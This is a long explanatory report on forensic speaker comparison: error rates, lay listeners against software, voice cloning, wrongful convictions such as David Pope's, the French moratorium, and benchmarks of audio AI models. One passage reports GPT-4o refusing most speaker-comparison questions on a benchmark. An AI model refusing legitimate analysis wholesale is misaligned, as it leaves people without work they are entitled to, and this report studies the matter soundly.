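NIST's evaluations use far more comparisons than a single case allows. According to *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (2025), by one of the competing teams, the most recent evaluation, in 2024, used recordings in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. Some comparisons paired a telephone call with the soundtrack of a video, or speech in one language with speech in another. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST also shortened the test clips and included recordings with several people talking. Eleven teams took part. Systems did much better when teams could train them on any data they liked, and better still when they could use video of the person's face as well as the voice.

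Greenberg and colleagues found that some systems did better when enrolled with three 10-second samples of a known speaker than with three 60-second samples, and that the overall difference between the two was smaller than they had expected. Weber and colleagues saw large gains from longer speech, but they varied the length of the questioned recording and always used two minutes of known speech. So a long sample of a suspect may not make up for a short clip of an unknown caller.

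### Can people do better by listening?

A user who doubts a model's answer may be tempted to play both clips and judge for herself. Judges and juries also compare voices by ear, and courts have often assumed that they are good at it. In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a US court excluded an expert's voice comparison, reasoning that jurors were "perfectly well-equipped" to compare voices themselves.

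Basu and colleagues tested that assumption. They recruited 53 listeners in Australia, 61 in the US and Canada, and 55 in Spain, Mexico and Chile, all with at least an undergraduate degree, to approximate an educated judge. Each listener heard 61 pairs of clips from forensic_eval_01, each clip about 15 seconds long, and could replay them as often as they liked. In 31 of the pairs, the speaker was the same. For each pair, listeners estimated how many times more likely the voices' properties were if the speaker was the same than if the speakers were different, or the reverse. The researchers could then compute a Cllr for each listener and compare it with that of E3FS3 on the same clips.

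None of the 169 listeners beat the software. E3FS3 had a Cllr of 0.42 and the best listener 0.51. More than half of the listeners had a Cllr of 1 or more, so a court would have done at least as well by ignoring them:

| Listeners | Number | Cllr of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 53 | 30 (57%) |
| North American | 61 | 33 (54%) |
| Spanish-speaking | 55 | 41 (75%) |

The software was also more accurate than every listener, putting 87% of the pairs on the correct side of 1. Most of the Australian listeners, who knew the accent, overestimated how well they would do, some by a wide margin.

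The listeners might have done somewhat better under other conditions. They worked online without supervision, and some may not have tried very hard. Few people are used to expressing an opinion as a likelihood ratio, and a listener who can tell voices apart but picks badly scaled numbers gets a poor Cllr. The researchers calibrated the software's output but not the listeners' answers. Basu and colleagues reply that nobody calibrates judges either. That is a fair point about courts, but the lack of calibration makes the result less informative about how well people hear differences between voices. Geoffrey Morrison, who co-wrote the paper, also directs a commercial forensic consultancy, an interest the paper declares. But a separate group, Hughes and colleagues, found a similar gap between software and British listeners, even after pooling and calibrating the listeners' answers. The pooled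 listeners had a Cllr of 0.69 at best, compared with 0.26 for the software. The software's EER was 4%, and individual listeners' EERs ranged from 13% to 67%.

Seeing the software's answer helped listeners, but it did not make them better than the software. Basu and colleagues showed the system's LR for each pair to another 57 North American listeners, who could still listen and enter their own number. They did much better than those who had only listened, but even the best of them had a Cllr of 0.43, slightly worse than the software's 0.42. The people who did best stayed close to the software's number. On average, then, listening made the result worse than the software's number alone.

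More than 90% of the listeners in the first experiment were more inclined than the software to judge that the speakers were different. In the second part of the series, Basu, Weber and colleagues tested high-quality versions of the clips and concluded that this bias was not caused by the noisy, mismatched recordings, which make any two clips sound less alike. The bias may not protect suspects in court, because the listeners knew nothing about any case, while a juror who hears a recording alongside the defendant's voice has already been told whom to expect.

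Juries deliberate, so in the third part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) had 23 groups of 5 to 12 Australians discuss 12 of the pairs over video calls and agree on an answer. Groups did better than individuals. Five of the 23 groups had a lower Cllr than the software, which scored 0.60 on these pairs. When answers were scored only as right or wrong, about half of the groups matched or beat the software.

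The comparison favoured the groups, though, because the researchers had picked the 12 pairs to cover the whole range of the software's earlier answers, which overrepresented its rare bad mistakes. When they instead repeatedly drew 12 pairs at random from the original 61, the software's most common Cllr was 0.41. With only 12 pairs, one answer can also change a group's score a good deal. The experiment shows that discussion helps, but not that a jury would do as well as a tested system.

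All three experiments used strangers' voices, so they don't measure how well the tenant would recognise Ben, whom she hears every week. They are relevant to a user who has never met either speaker and wants to check the model's answer by listening. That check is weak, and the user's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

### What breaks a comparison

**Short clips.** Error rates rise steeply when there are only a few seconds of speech to average. Basu and colleagues cite a test in which older software had an EER of 7% with 20 seconds of each recording and 23% with 5 seconds. People may have outperformed that generation of software on clips shorter than about 2 seconds. In a study by Park and colleagues, the combined and calibrated answers of many listeners had a Cllr of 0.425, compared with 0.737 for the software. Newer systems are more accurate on short clips, but E3FS3's results show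 that they still lose much of their accuracy at 5 seconds.

**Disguise and raised voices.** Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which software did substantially worse when it compared shouting or whispering with normal speech. Ordinary changes of style, such as from reading aloud to talking to a pet, also caused problems. A threatening call is likely to contain shouting, while a police interview usually does not. An examiner can follow Weber and colleagues and cut out the shouted parts, but may then have only a few seconds left. Disguising a voice mostly causes missed matches, whereas impersonation is an attempt to cause a false match.

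**Relatives.** Brothers often share an accent and some anatomy, so their voices may be more alike than those of two unrelated men. Suppose that the scores in the worked example centre on 1 instead of 0 for comparisons between the suspect and his brother. A brother would score 3 or higher about 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.13% for an unrelated man. If the brother is the only realistic alternative, a score of 3 gives an LR of e^1.5, or about 4.5, instead of 55. The shift of 1 is invented to illustrate how much a family resemblance could weaken the evidence.

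**Different languages.** A bilingual suspect may use one language on the phone and another in the interview. Changing language can shift the scores, so a system calibrated on pairs of English recordings may give the wrong LR when one recording is in Arabic. Researchers are still working on this problem, and 42 teams entered the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge, a contest in comparing voices across languages. The results for the Spanish-speaking listeners suggest that people also find unfamiliar languages harder.

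**The wrong comparison group.** A regional accent looks rare when the test speakers don't have it, just as an ordinary male pitch looked rare among women, so people from that region get more false matches. Accuracy can also differ between groups even when the test speakers are well chosen. In the tests by Weber and colleagues, Cllr was lower for men than for women in 29 of the 30 combinations of codec and length. With 30 seconds of speech, the women's Cllr was about 1.3 to 1.7 times the men's, depending on the codec. They could not tell whether the difference came from how they had trained the system, from the voices themselves, or from the larger set of women, which may have contained more pairs who sounded alike. The test included only Australian speakers, so it can't show how accents affect accuracy.

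### Cloned voices

All the errors so far concern whether two recordings contain the same voice. Voice cloning software can imitate a particular person from a short sample of their speech, so a comparison can correctly find that the voices are the same even though the person never said the words in one of the recordings.

Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barrington and colleagues with AI clones of more than 200 people's voices. Listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker in about 80% of trials, but recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In a separate study, 529 listeners correctly classified recordings as real or fake in 73% of trials. In one case in Maryland, somebody used AI to produce a recording in which a high-school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal had to go on leave, and police guarded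 his home because of threats against his family. Anyone who compared the recording with his real voice might well have concluded that he was the speaker.

To calculate a likelihood ratio, the examiner compares how probable the evidence is if the suspect spoke with how probable it is if another man from the relevant population spoke. Neither hypothesis covers a clone of the suspect's voice. If a clone is good enough to score like the real man, the likelihood ratio between "he spoke" and "somebody cloned him" is about 1, so the voice comparison cannot help to choose between them.

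Suppose that before the voice evidence, another man is ten times as likely as the suspect to have made the threatening call in his own voice, and a clone of the suspect's voice is a tenth as likely as the suspect himself. A likelihood ratio (LR) of 55 multiplies the weights of both the suspect and the clone, because the recording would sound like him in either case. The weights become 55 for the suspect, 5.5 for a clone and 10 for another man, so the probability that the suspect spoke is about 78%. Without the possibility of a clone, it would be about 85%. A better system could raise the LR to a million and nearly rule out another man speaking in his own voice, but the probability that the suspect spoke could not exceed 10 in 11, or about 91%. Only evidence about the recording itself, such as phone records or a check for signs of synthesis, can raise that ceiling.

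Yang and colleagues report that the acoustic signs of synthetic speech vary with the speaker, the sounds and the program that produced it, and that detectors may learn quirks of their training data instead of features common to all clones. They recommend testing whether a recording is a clone of a particular person, by comparing it with genuine recordings of that person, rather than whether it is synthetic in general. This requires reference recordings and a specialist, and a user who asks an audio model whether a voicemail is really from her boss probably has neither. If the voicemail is a clone, a model that answers "yes, that is his voice" could be right that the voices match and still help the person who cloned him.

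## Wrongful convictions and detentions based on voice evidence

A wrong voice comparison can put a person in prison only if someone reports it with more confidence than it deserves and a court accepts the report without finding out how often the method fails. Better methods make wrong comparisons rarer, but they don't stop examiners from claiming certainty or make judges ask for error rates.

### How spectrograms gained the authority of fingerprints

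Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the sound spectrograph in the 1940s. The machine draws a picture of speech, called a spectrogram, in which time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and darker marks mean more intense sound. Bell publicly presented the machine as a tool for studying speech and making it visible to deaf people. During the Second World War, Bell researchers also secretly studied whether spectrograms could identify speakers on intercepted enemy radio.

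Yang and colleagues describe "Voice Print Identification", a classified report that C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp completed in 1944. Gray and Kopp knew that microphones, emotions and deliberate disguise could alter a voice print. They wanted examiners to compare many features together and to check the closest match by listening. They also proposed collecting data on how common each feature was, which anticipates typicality in a modern likelihood ratio (LR). No released record shows that anyone tested the procedure successfully.

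In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, a Bell physicist, published a much simpler version. The examiner placed spectrograms of ten common words from the two recordings side by side and compared them by eye, without needing to listen. Kersta reported 99.65% correct identifications. But his experiments used isolated words recorded at about the same time, and they were closed-set, meaning the speaker was always among the candidates. His figure therefore doesn't measure how well examiners can tell whether the speaker is among the candidates at all, which a court has to decide.

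Kersta soon took the method to court. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. King* (1968) concerns the first known use of a voiceprint to identify a defendant in California. In December 1965, CBS broadcast a documentary about the Watts riots in Los Angeles. In it, a young man whose face was not visible talked about setting fires. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), police arrested an 18-year-old, taped an interview with him in jail and sent both recordings to Kersta, who said the voices matched.

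At the trial, Kersta claimed that his method was comparable in accuracy to fingerprinting. Seven scientific and technical witnesses opposed him. One of them, Louis Gerstman, had monitored Kersta's work at Bell and testified that his tests were neither reliable nor valid. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged compared the method to palmistry. Kersta admitted that his process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective. The defendant was still convicted, but the appeal court ruled that the method was too uncertain for cases in which a defendant's life or liberty was at stake.

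### What the error rates supported

Supporters then tried to measure the method's reliability. Much of their evidence came from a large 1972 study in which Oscar Tosi's team at Michigan State University trained 29 examiners, who made 34,996 visual comparisons. In the conditions closest to casework, examiners who had to give an answer made about 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations. The team estimated that letting them answer "no opinion" would have reduced both rates, cutting false eliminations to about 5%.

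These figures are far from the certainty that people associate with fingerprints. Suppose that examiners wrongly matched 6% of different-speaker pairs and correctly matched 87% of same-speaker pairs. A declared match would be about 14.5 times (0.87/0.06) as probable if one person made both recordings as if two people did. That is "moderate support" on the modern verbal scale. If the suspect were one of 101 equally likely people, the probability that he was the speaker would be only about 13% after a match.

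Laboratory error rates may not match those in real cases. A panel of speech scientists led by Richard Bolt objected in 1973 that Tosi's voice identification experiments had not covered mimicry, disguise or emotional stress. Errors in those experiments had also increased when the two recordings came from different occasions. In one bomb-threat prosecution, according to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Law* (1974), police had the suspect imitate the unknown caller's voice and accent, then sent the imitation for spectrographic comparison with the real call.

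An FBI survey published in 1986 found much lower error rates. FBI examiners had reached a decision in 34.8% of 2,000 comparisons, with 0.31% false identifications and 0.53% false eliminations. Those percentages represent only a handful of errors in about 700 decisions, and declining to decide the other comparisons probably helped keep the rates low. A larger problem is that the comparisons came from casework, where the correct answers weren't known. An error was counted only if somebody discovered it, so a false match that helped convict an innocent person may have been counted as correct.

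Courts disagreed about whether juries should hear this evidence. In a dissent in *Pope v. State* (1988), Justice McClung of the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas listed 20 rulings, ten admitting the evidence and ten excluding it. The outcome depended heavily on the legal test. Twelve of the courts asked whether the relevant scientists generally accepted the method, and nine excluded the evidence. The other eight used looser tests, which mostly asked whether the evidence was relevant and helpful, and seven admitted it, two of them only to corroborate other evidence.

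In 1976 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to settle the scientific question. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *On the Theory and Practice of Voice Identification* (1979), urged great caution. It found that examiners relied on limited science and their own experience. They assumed that speech varies less within one person than between people, but lacked representative data to show it. The FBI stopped its examiners from testifying about spectrograms but kept using spectrograms in investigations, where no opposing expert would challenge the results.

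Many courts carried on as before. *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony* (2009), a study of the trials of people later cleared by DNA tests, quotes a legal treatise's complaint that judges acted "as if the NAS Report did not exist". Litigants were still trying to use the method this century. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, this time the defendants wanted to use spectrographic identification, and the government argued that it failed the federal standard for expert evidence.

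### David Shawn Pope

At about six in the morning on 25 July 1985, a woman in Garland, Texas, woke to find a man standing over her with a knife. He raped her and fled. Over the following days, a man phoned her repeatedly. Her answering machine recorded a call on 27 July, and on 2 August, at the police's request, she kept him talking while a machine recorded the conversation. In another call, he said he had knocked on her door on the night of the rape and asked for Pat. A man had done so the evening before the attack. The caller was therefore very probably the rapist, so identifying his voice could solve the case.

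Police arrested David Shawn Pope on 28 August at the woman's apartment complex. The managers had evicted him in June, but he still sometimes slept in his car on the grounds. He agreed to read parts of the call transcripts onto a tape. Police sensibly used the woman's own recording equipment, which removed one difference between his tape and the recorded calls. Pope later told the jury that he had made the tape to prove his innocence.

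The main voice expert for the prosecution was Henry Truby, who had a doctorate in acoustic phonetics and 40 years in the field. He compared spectrograms from the two sets of recordings and found "10-15 similar patterns". He said he had found enough to convince himself, then taken a few more to reinforce his opinion. The prosecutor asked whether only one person "in the whole wide world" could have made both recordings, and Truby answered "Exactly". He gave the same answer when asked whether the voice was unique, like a fingerprint.

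His comparison was almost certainly wrong. In January 1999 the Dallas County District Attorney's Office received an anonymous phone tip that supported Pope's claim of innocence. According to the Innocence Project's *Freed in Dallas* (2009), DNA tests on the rape kit then excluded Pope and matched a convicted rapist. DNA cannot show whose voice was compared with Pope's, but the speaker's knowledge of that night makes the real attacker by far the most likely.

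Truby's testimony would have been misleading even if he had been right, because he reported similarities without saying how many other men would have shown 10 to 15 of the same patterns. By the calculation above, the best evidence for spectrogram matching in 1986 would have supported an LR of roughly 15 for a declared match, but Truby claimed certainty. *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony* found that no study supported the claim that only one person could have produced such patterns. The same fault was common in other fields. An analyst in a Kentucky case called a feature of a hair "unusual" while admitting that there were no statistics on how often it occurred.

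The Texas jurors also heard Stuart Ritterman, a professor called by the defence, testify that spectrography was "totally unsuitable" for identifying voices. He said that, apart from Tosi's work, he had seen no study with an accuracy above 78%. The jury still convicted Pope in February 1986 and sentenced him to 45 years. Nobody had tested Truby on recordings whose speakers were known. The jurors had to choose between two experts' general opinions of the method, with no measurement of how well it worked on calls like these.

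The majority of the appeal court declined to decide whether Texas courts should admit spectrograms, because it considered the other evidence overwhelming. It said that the spectrograms "did not contribute to the conviction". McClung disagreed and would have excluded the spectrograms, which he called "extremely damaging".

McClung's account of the other evidence makes the majority's view hard to accept:

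- **The eyewitness.** Police showed the woman six photographs. Pope was the only blond, tanned white man among them, and she still did not pick him. She identified him later in a live lineup in which, according to McClung, he was again the only man who fitted her description.
- **The knife.** Police found a steak knife in Pope's car that resembled a set in the woman's kitchen. But the type was very common, and Pope, who was living in the car, kept many kitchen utensils there.
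- **The trousers.** A pair from Pope's car did not fit the description that she had given to police after the attack, and it was unclear whether he could even get into them.

The majority also relied on voice evidence that did not involve spectrograms. The woman had recognised Pope's voice as the rapist's, and the jurors could compare the tapes with his voice themselves. This evidence would have remained even if Truby's testimony had been excluded, but the experiments with lay listeners are a reason to give it little weight.

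No record shows how the jurors weighed the evidence, and they might have convicted Pope on the mistaken eyewitness's testimony without the spectrograms. But her identification was shaky, and Truby appeared to confirm it with independent scientific evidence, which seems likely to have influenced the verdict.

Pope remained in prison after the DNA result. Santa Clara University's *David Pope* reports that Governor George W. Bush refused to sign a pardon, and that the time limit for prosecuting the real attacker had passed. Pope had spent 15 years in prison when Governor Rick Perry pardoned him on 2 February 2001.

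### Voices recognised by ear

Witnesses can also misidentify a voice when no expert is involved, and DNA tests have exposed several such errors. In 1982 or 1983, a man wearing a bandana over the lower half of his face assaulted a 12-year-old boy in a Dallas apartment. The next day, the boy heard a voice in a nearby shop that he believed was the attacker's. It belonged to James Waller, whose family were the only Black residents of the boy's apartment complex. The jury convicted Waller after 46 minutes, although he had an alibi and was much taller and heavier than the man the boy had described.

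In Waller's case, the voice mattered most at the start, because it led the boy to a man he then identified by sight. A forensic analyst testified that three hair fragments differed from Waller's hair, which should have raised doubts, but then told the jury that they could still have come from elsewhere on his body. Waller spent about ten years in prison before his parole in 1993. Further DNA tests proved his innocence, and he received a pardon in 2007.

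A court convicted Keith Turner of rape in 1983 after his accuser identified him by sight and by voice. She knew him slightly because they worked for branches of the same company. He served four years and received a pardon in 2005, after DNA tests cleared him. Scientific American's *Voice Analysis Should Be Used with Caution in Court* describes the Canadian case of Guy Paul Morin, who received a life sentence in 1992 for the murder of a nine-year-old girl. The girl's mother said she recognised his voice, although the prosecution also had other evidence. A DNA test cleared him three years later.

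These cases involved no expert report that could overstate the evidence, but a confident witness can have much the same effect on a jury. The courts also had less to test than in Pope's case, because a laboratory cannot re-examine a witness's memory of a voice. Witnesses can be wrong even about voices they know. Scientific American describes a 2000 study in which volunteers who knew one another tried to recognise recordings of the group. They made many mistakes, and one failed to recognise his own voice.

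### Jérôme Prieto and the French moratorium

French speech scientists opposed voice identification in court before Jérôme Prieto was imprisoned because of it. In October 1989 the interior ministry invited proposals for a system to identify speakers from tape recordings. According to *1990-2020*, a history of the dispute by the speech researcher Jean-François Bonastre, the country's speech laboratories agreed not to apply. They feared that the ministry wanted a working tool before the science could support one.

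In 1990 a group of scientists voted for a motion stating that, to their knowledge, identifying a person by voice was an unsolved problem. They said that listening, visual analysis and automatic analysis were all unreliable, and that results would be worse on short, noisy recordings. They wanted specialists to demonstrate their competence before accepting any case, and offered to help build databases and test methods.

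The ministry gave the contract to a laboratory that worked on materials and measurement. A company that grew out of the laboratory patented a voice identification system, which a court rejected in 1992. Even so, a national police laboratory later hired the company's manager, who produced dozens of expert reports.

Prieto's case followed a few years later. Police wrongly identified his voice in a phone call claiming responsibility for a car bombing, and he spent 10 months in prison. The voice evidence contributed more clearly here than in Pope's case, since Bonastre describes its role as crucial.

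The comparison was wrong, and Bonastre says the affair exposed immature methods and, in some cases, experts with too little training in speech. It is less clear whether the experts also overstated their findings, because the accounts by Bonastre and Scientific American do not give the wording of the experts' report. The judicial failure is clearer, since the authorities kept a man in prison based on a method that the country's speech scientists had already told the government was unproven.

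The French system also made expert reports difficult to check. Boë and Bonastre (2012), in *L'identification du locuteur*, explain that defence lawyers gained the right to pass these reports to outside scientists only on 30 September 1996. Courts had no official category for voice identification experts, so people could register under headings such as building acoustics or sound recording. When scientists read the reports, they found that some of the experts had trained in economics, business management or sound engineering.

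In 1997, after the Prieto affair, the scientists reaffirmed their motion. They also petitioned for courts to stop using voice comparisons until the method had been scientifically validated. According to Bonastre, the petition stopped academic researchers from presenting themselves as court experts on voices. They instead testified as unpaid scientific witnesses, usually at the defence's request, and tried to say only what published research supported. This gave courts the independent criticism that had been missing in Prieto's case, but often only on appeal, when the defendant might already have spent years in prison.

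The police and gendarmerie laboratories became more cautious and took fewer cases, so investigators turned to LIPSADON, a private laboratory founded in 2008. Its director, who listed no scientific degree, said he had completed more than 350 expert assessments. Boë and Bonastre examined his reports from four cases. The director listened to recordings for six weeks and then claimed to be a "familiar listener". In one case, the man he claimed to be familiar with spoke only Arabic, a language the director did not speak. His checklist of vocal qualities included "eunuch", and his list of speech styles included "barbaric" and "fatalistic". He also compared spectrograms by eye, although the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics had resolved in 2007 that examiners should no longer do so.

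Boë and Bonastre object that the reports claimed far more than the method could support, and courts kept commissioning them for years because judges had no organised way of sharing their doubts. They do not show that any of these four defendants was innocent, but an overstated report can do harm even when the police have the right person, since a court that accepts it will probably accept the next one.

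The moratorium persuaded careful people to stop, but it did not reduce the demand for voice comparisons, and a less careful supplier took over some of the work. Something similar could happen if the makers of the leading audio models refuse to compare voices while other suppliers offer to do so without publishing error rates. The French scientists were still right to refuse, because they had no validated method in 1990. Their refusal might have worked better if courts had also required anyone who took the work to pass a test.

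French researchers have since moved closer to that approach. In 2017 two national police laboratories joined three academic laboratories and the national metrology institute in VoxCrim, a project to develop a procedure for accrediting voice comparison methods and to train the people who use them. The 1990 motion was still in force, unamended, in 2020. The AFCP, the French speech scientists' association, organised a public meeting in Lyon called *La preuve scientifique et la voix* (2026). Its programme listed an investigating judge and a police scientist as speakers alongside researchers, and included sessions on voice comparison, deepfakes and the difference between scientific knowledge and scientific proof.

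## How well general-purpose audio models recognise speakers

A general-purpose audio model can recognise a speaker in two ways. It can compare two recordings and judge whether the same person is speaking, as a manager might want when trying to trace an anonymous complaint. It can also name the speaker in a single recording, but only if it learned that voice in training. GPT-4o has been poor at comparing strangers' voices and sometimes very good at naming famous ones, so testing one ability reveals little about the other.

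### Comparing two recordings

Testers need a score for each pair of recordings to calculate an equal error rate (EER), but most commercial audio models return only text. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* therefore uses the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, as the score.

The researchers used VoxCeleb1, which covers 1,251 celebrities and comes with three standard lists of pairs. The hard list never pairs a man with a woman. For comparison, they also tested ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used neural network that produces speaker embeddings. These are the EERs, where 50% is chance:

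| System | Original list | Extended list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 22.6% | 21.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.2% | 37.1% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.0% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 43.6% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1% | 45.6% | 44.3% |
| ECAPA-TDNN (dedicated) | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

GPT-4o probably relies heavily on gender, which it reported correctly 97% of the time. If half of the different-speaker pairs contain a man and a woman, a model that could detect only gender would reject all of those pairs and guess on the rest. If it answered "same" for two-thirds of the same-gender pairs, it would miss a third of the true matches and falsely match a third of the different-speaker pairs, giving an EER of 33%. GPT-4o does better than that on the original list, so it must use something besides gender. On the hard list, where gender doesn't help,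 its error rate rises to 38.9%.

Gemini 3 Flash reported gender correctly 92% of the time, yet its EER stayed near 45% on all three lists. It evidently made little use of its own descriptions when it assigned confidence scores. None of the models used more than 16 different confidence values. Part of the weakness may therefore come from how the models express confidence.

The models still perform poorly with better scoring. With a downloadable model, researchers can get a much finer score by reading the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no". Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, did this for three such models and found EERs of 32%, 33% and 62% on the original list, the last of which is worse than chance.

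### What a bare "yes" is worth

An EER can be converted into the strength of a "yes". At the equal-error threshold, a system accepts a share of 1 − EER of the same-speaker pairs and a share equal to the EER of the different-speaker pairs. The likelihood ratio (LR) of a "yes" is therefore

LR = (1 − EER) / EER

The last column of this table shows what a "yes" would mean for the manager if any of 101 employees could equally well have made the complaint:

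| System and list | EER | LR of a "yes" | Probability that the employee made the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio, original list | 22.6% | 3.4 | about 3% |
| GPT-4o audio, hard list | 38.9% | 1.6 | about 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, original list | 45.1% | 1.2 | about 1% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, original list | 0.9% | 111 | about 53% |

The probability was already about 1% before the comparison, so a "yes" from Gemini 3 Flash barely changes it. A "yes" from GPT-4o triples it to about 3%, but the employee is still very probably innocent. Even a "yes" from the dedicated system only raises it to close to 50%.

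These LRs hold only for VoxCeleb1. Its speakers are celebrities, and a model that has learned a celebrity's voice may match two clips of that person more easily than two clips of an employee. Recording quality also matters. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the voice-AI company Hume AI, tested an ECAPA-TDNN network on emotionally expressive speech, and the network classified 88% of pairs correctly. If its errors were split evenly between false and missed matches, its "yes" had an LR of about 7, compared with 111 on VoxCeleb1.

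The formula also assumes that the model switches from "no" to "yes" at the equal-error threshold, which it may not do. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio had an EER of 33.4%, which would give its "yes" an LR of 2. But when they used its answers directly, it answered "yes" to practically every pair, so its "yes" had an LR of about 1.

### Different recordings and newer models

The manager's two recordings probably came from different phones, perhaps in different rooms. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, tested three downloadable models under this kind of mismatch. Half of the pairs in each condition had the same speaker, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers tried several ways of presenting the clips, and the best overall was to join them with a second of silence and ask how many people were speaking. This is how the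 three models did with that method:

| Condition | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clips longer than 6 seconds | 59–74% |
| Different speakers always of the same gender | 59–70% |
| Different recording devices | 52–57% |
| Different dialects | 50–58% |
| Different distances from the microphone | 51–55% |
| Clips shorter than 2 seconds | 51–55% |

So the models did best on long clips and were close to guessing under the mismatches that are common in real disputes.

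Models seem better at choosing the closest voice than at deciding whether two voices match. *SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve audio models five turns by one speaker in a dialogue, plus a sample of that speaker's voice. In two-thirds of the dialogues, voice-conversion software had replaced the voice in one turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best balanced accuracy at detecting a replacement, 65%, where 50% is chance. GPT-4o audio scored 52%. Some models were far too lenient. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97% of the untouched dialogues but caught only 12% of the replacements with a similar voice.

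When the researchers instead asked which of three voices was closest to the speaker's, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would score 33%. GPT-4o scored 41%, and ECAPA-TDNN embeddings about 99%. This matches the difference between closed-set and open-set identification. A model that ranks voices well but has no reliable threshold might identify which of the tenant's four neighbours sounds most like the speaker, but it would be much worse at detecting that Deniz's cousin had come instead.

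Ayllon and colleagues tested the newest commercial models with published results, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5. On 200 pairs of clips, half from the same speaker, the best general-purpose model was right 69% of the time when it received the clips separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 73% when the researchers joined the clips with a beep. The three dedicated systems scored between 81.5% and 89.5%. With 200 pairs, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the gap between 69% and 73% may be chance. The gap between the general-purpose models and the best dedicated systems is too large to be chance.

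These models also seem to detect broad traits much better than the finer details that distinguish one person from another. *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026) includes a test in which models hear a voice and choose between a matching written description and a false one. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose correctly 97% of the time when the descriptions differed in gender, 92% when they differed in accent, and 52%, about the same as guessing, when the false description was nearly right. Because the test involves matching a voice to text, it can't show exactly how well the model would compare two recordings, but the pattern resembles the drop on VoxCeleb1's hard list.

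Refusals make it harder to measure how well a model recognises speakers. On *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian languages, GPT-4o refused 89.5% of questions about whether two clips had the same speaker and answered all the others correctly. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, a version of GPT-4o gave an unusable answer for only 0.05% of the pairs but made many mistakes. The tests differed in languages, question wording and possibly model version, so it is unclear why the results differ. The perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy because the model may have answered only the easiest tenth of the questions.

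No published test of speaker recognition seems to cover the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Results from earlier models are a weak guide to how these would do, because newer models have not always done better, as Gemini 3 Flash's results show.

### How quickly training closes the gap

Developers mostly train audio models to understand words, which may be why these models compare voices poorly. A fairly small amount of extra training makes them better at it.

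The easiest way to make a language model recognise speakers is to give it the output of a dedicated system. Thebaud, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM*, passed ECAPA-TDNN's speaker embeddings to a language model through a small connecting layer, trained only that layer, and got an EER of 8.8%. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* also adjusted a small part of the language model, TinyLLaMA, which has only 1.1 billion parameters. It got lower EERs of 1.9% on the original list, 1.0% on the extended list and 2.2% on the hard list. By the formula above, a "yes" on the original list would have an LR of about 52.

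The researchers then repeated the training with 600 speakers and 12.4 hours of speech, a small fraction of the original data. The EERs were still between 2.2% and 3.6%. A language model three times the size did much worse, with EERs between 15% and 21%, and the researchers could not explain why.

In these systems, ECAPA-TDNN already tells voices apart, which is the difficult part, and the language model learns to interpret its output. Li and colleagues show that a general-purpose model can also learn to tell voices apart itself. They first trained the sound-processing part of Qwen2.5-Omni, a downloadable model, to distinguish 5,994 speakers. They then froze that part and trained the language model on 200,000 pairs of clips labelled "same" or "different". Training used two graphics processors.

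| Test list | EER before training | EER after training |
|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1, original | 32.0% | 4.4% |
| VoxCeleb1, hard | 44.7% | 9.4% |
| CN-Celeb (Chinese speech) | 31.9% | 16.7% |

The improvement was much smaller on the Chinese recordings, which differed from the training data, so a developer who saw only the VoxCeleb1 results would overestimate the model. Ren and colleagues trained their model on data from several sources, but it still mostly did worse than ECAPA-TDNN. It was right 89.5% of the time on clips longer than six seconds, compared with 95.6% for ECAPA-TDNN, but was slightly ahead on clips shorter than two seconds, at 80.9% compared with 78.8%.

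*SpeakerLLM* (Nam, Heo and colleagues, 2026) combines a dedicated speaker encoder with a small language model. Its basic version was right 96.1% of the time when asked whether two recordings had the same speaker, while three general-purpose models scored between 54% and 65% on the same questions. A second version explains its answers by describing the recording conditions and then how compatible the two speakers' traits are before giving its decision, and it was right 97.1% of the time.

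The model's explanations were much less reliable than its decisions. Its summary of whether the speakers' traits matched agreed with the researchers' labels only 63.6% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 52.9%. A user who checked a decision by reading the explanation could therefore reject a correct decision or accept a wrong one. The model was also weakest when two different people had similar traits, which is when an investigator would most need it. It correctly told them apart in 80% of these pairs, against 95% of all different-speaker pairs.

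Extra training does not solve the problem of cloned voices either. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (2026) covers models that must both match the speaker and reject fake speech. They performed close to random without special training and much better with it. But adding a component that improved speaker matching made them substantially worse at detecting fakes, until the researchers changed the design again. A developer who improves only the matching could produce a model that more confidently accepts a cloned voice as the real speaker.

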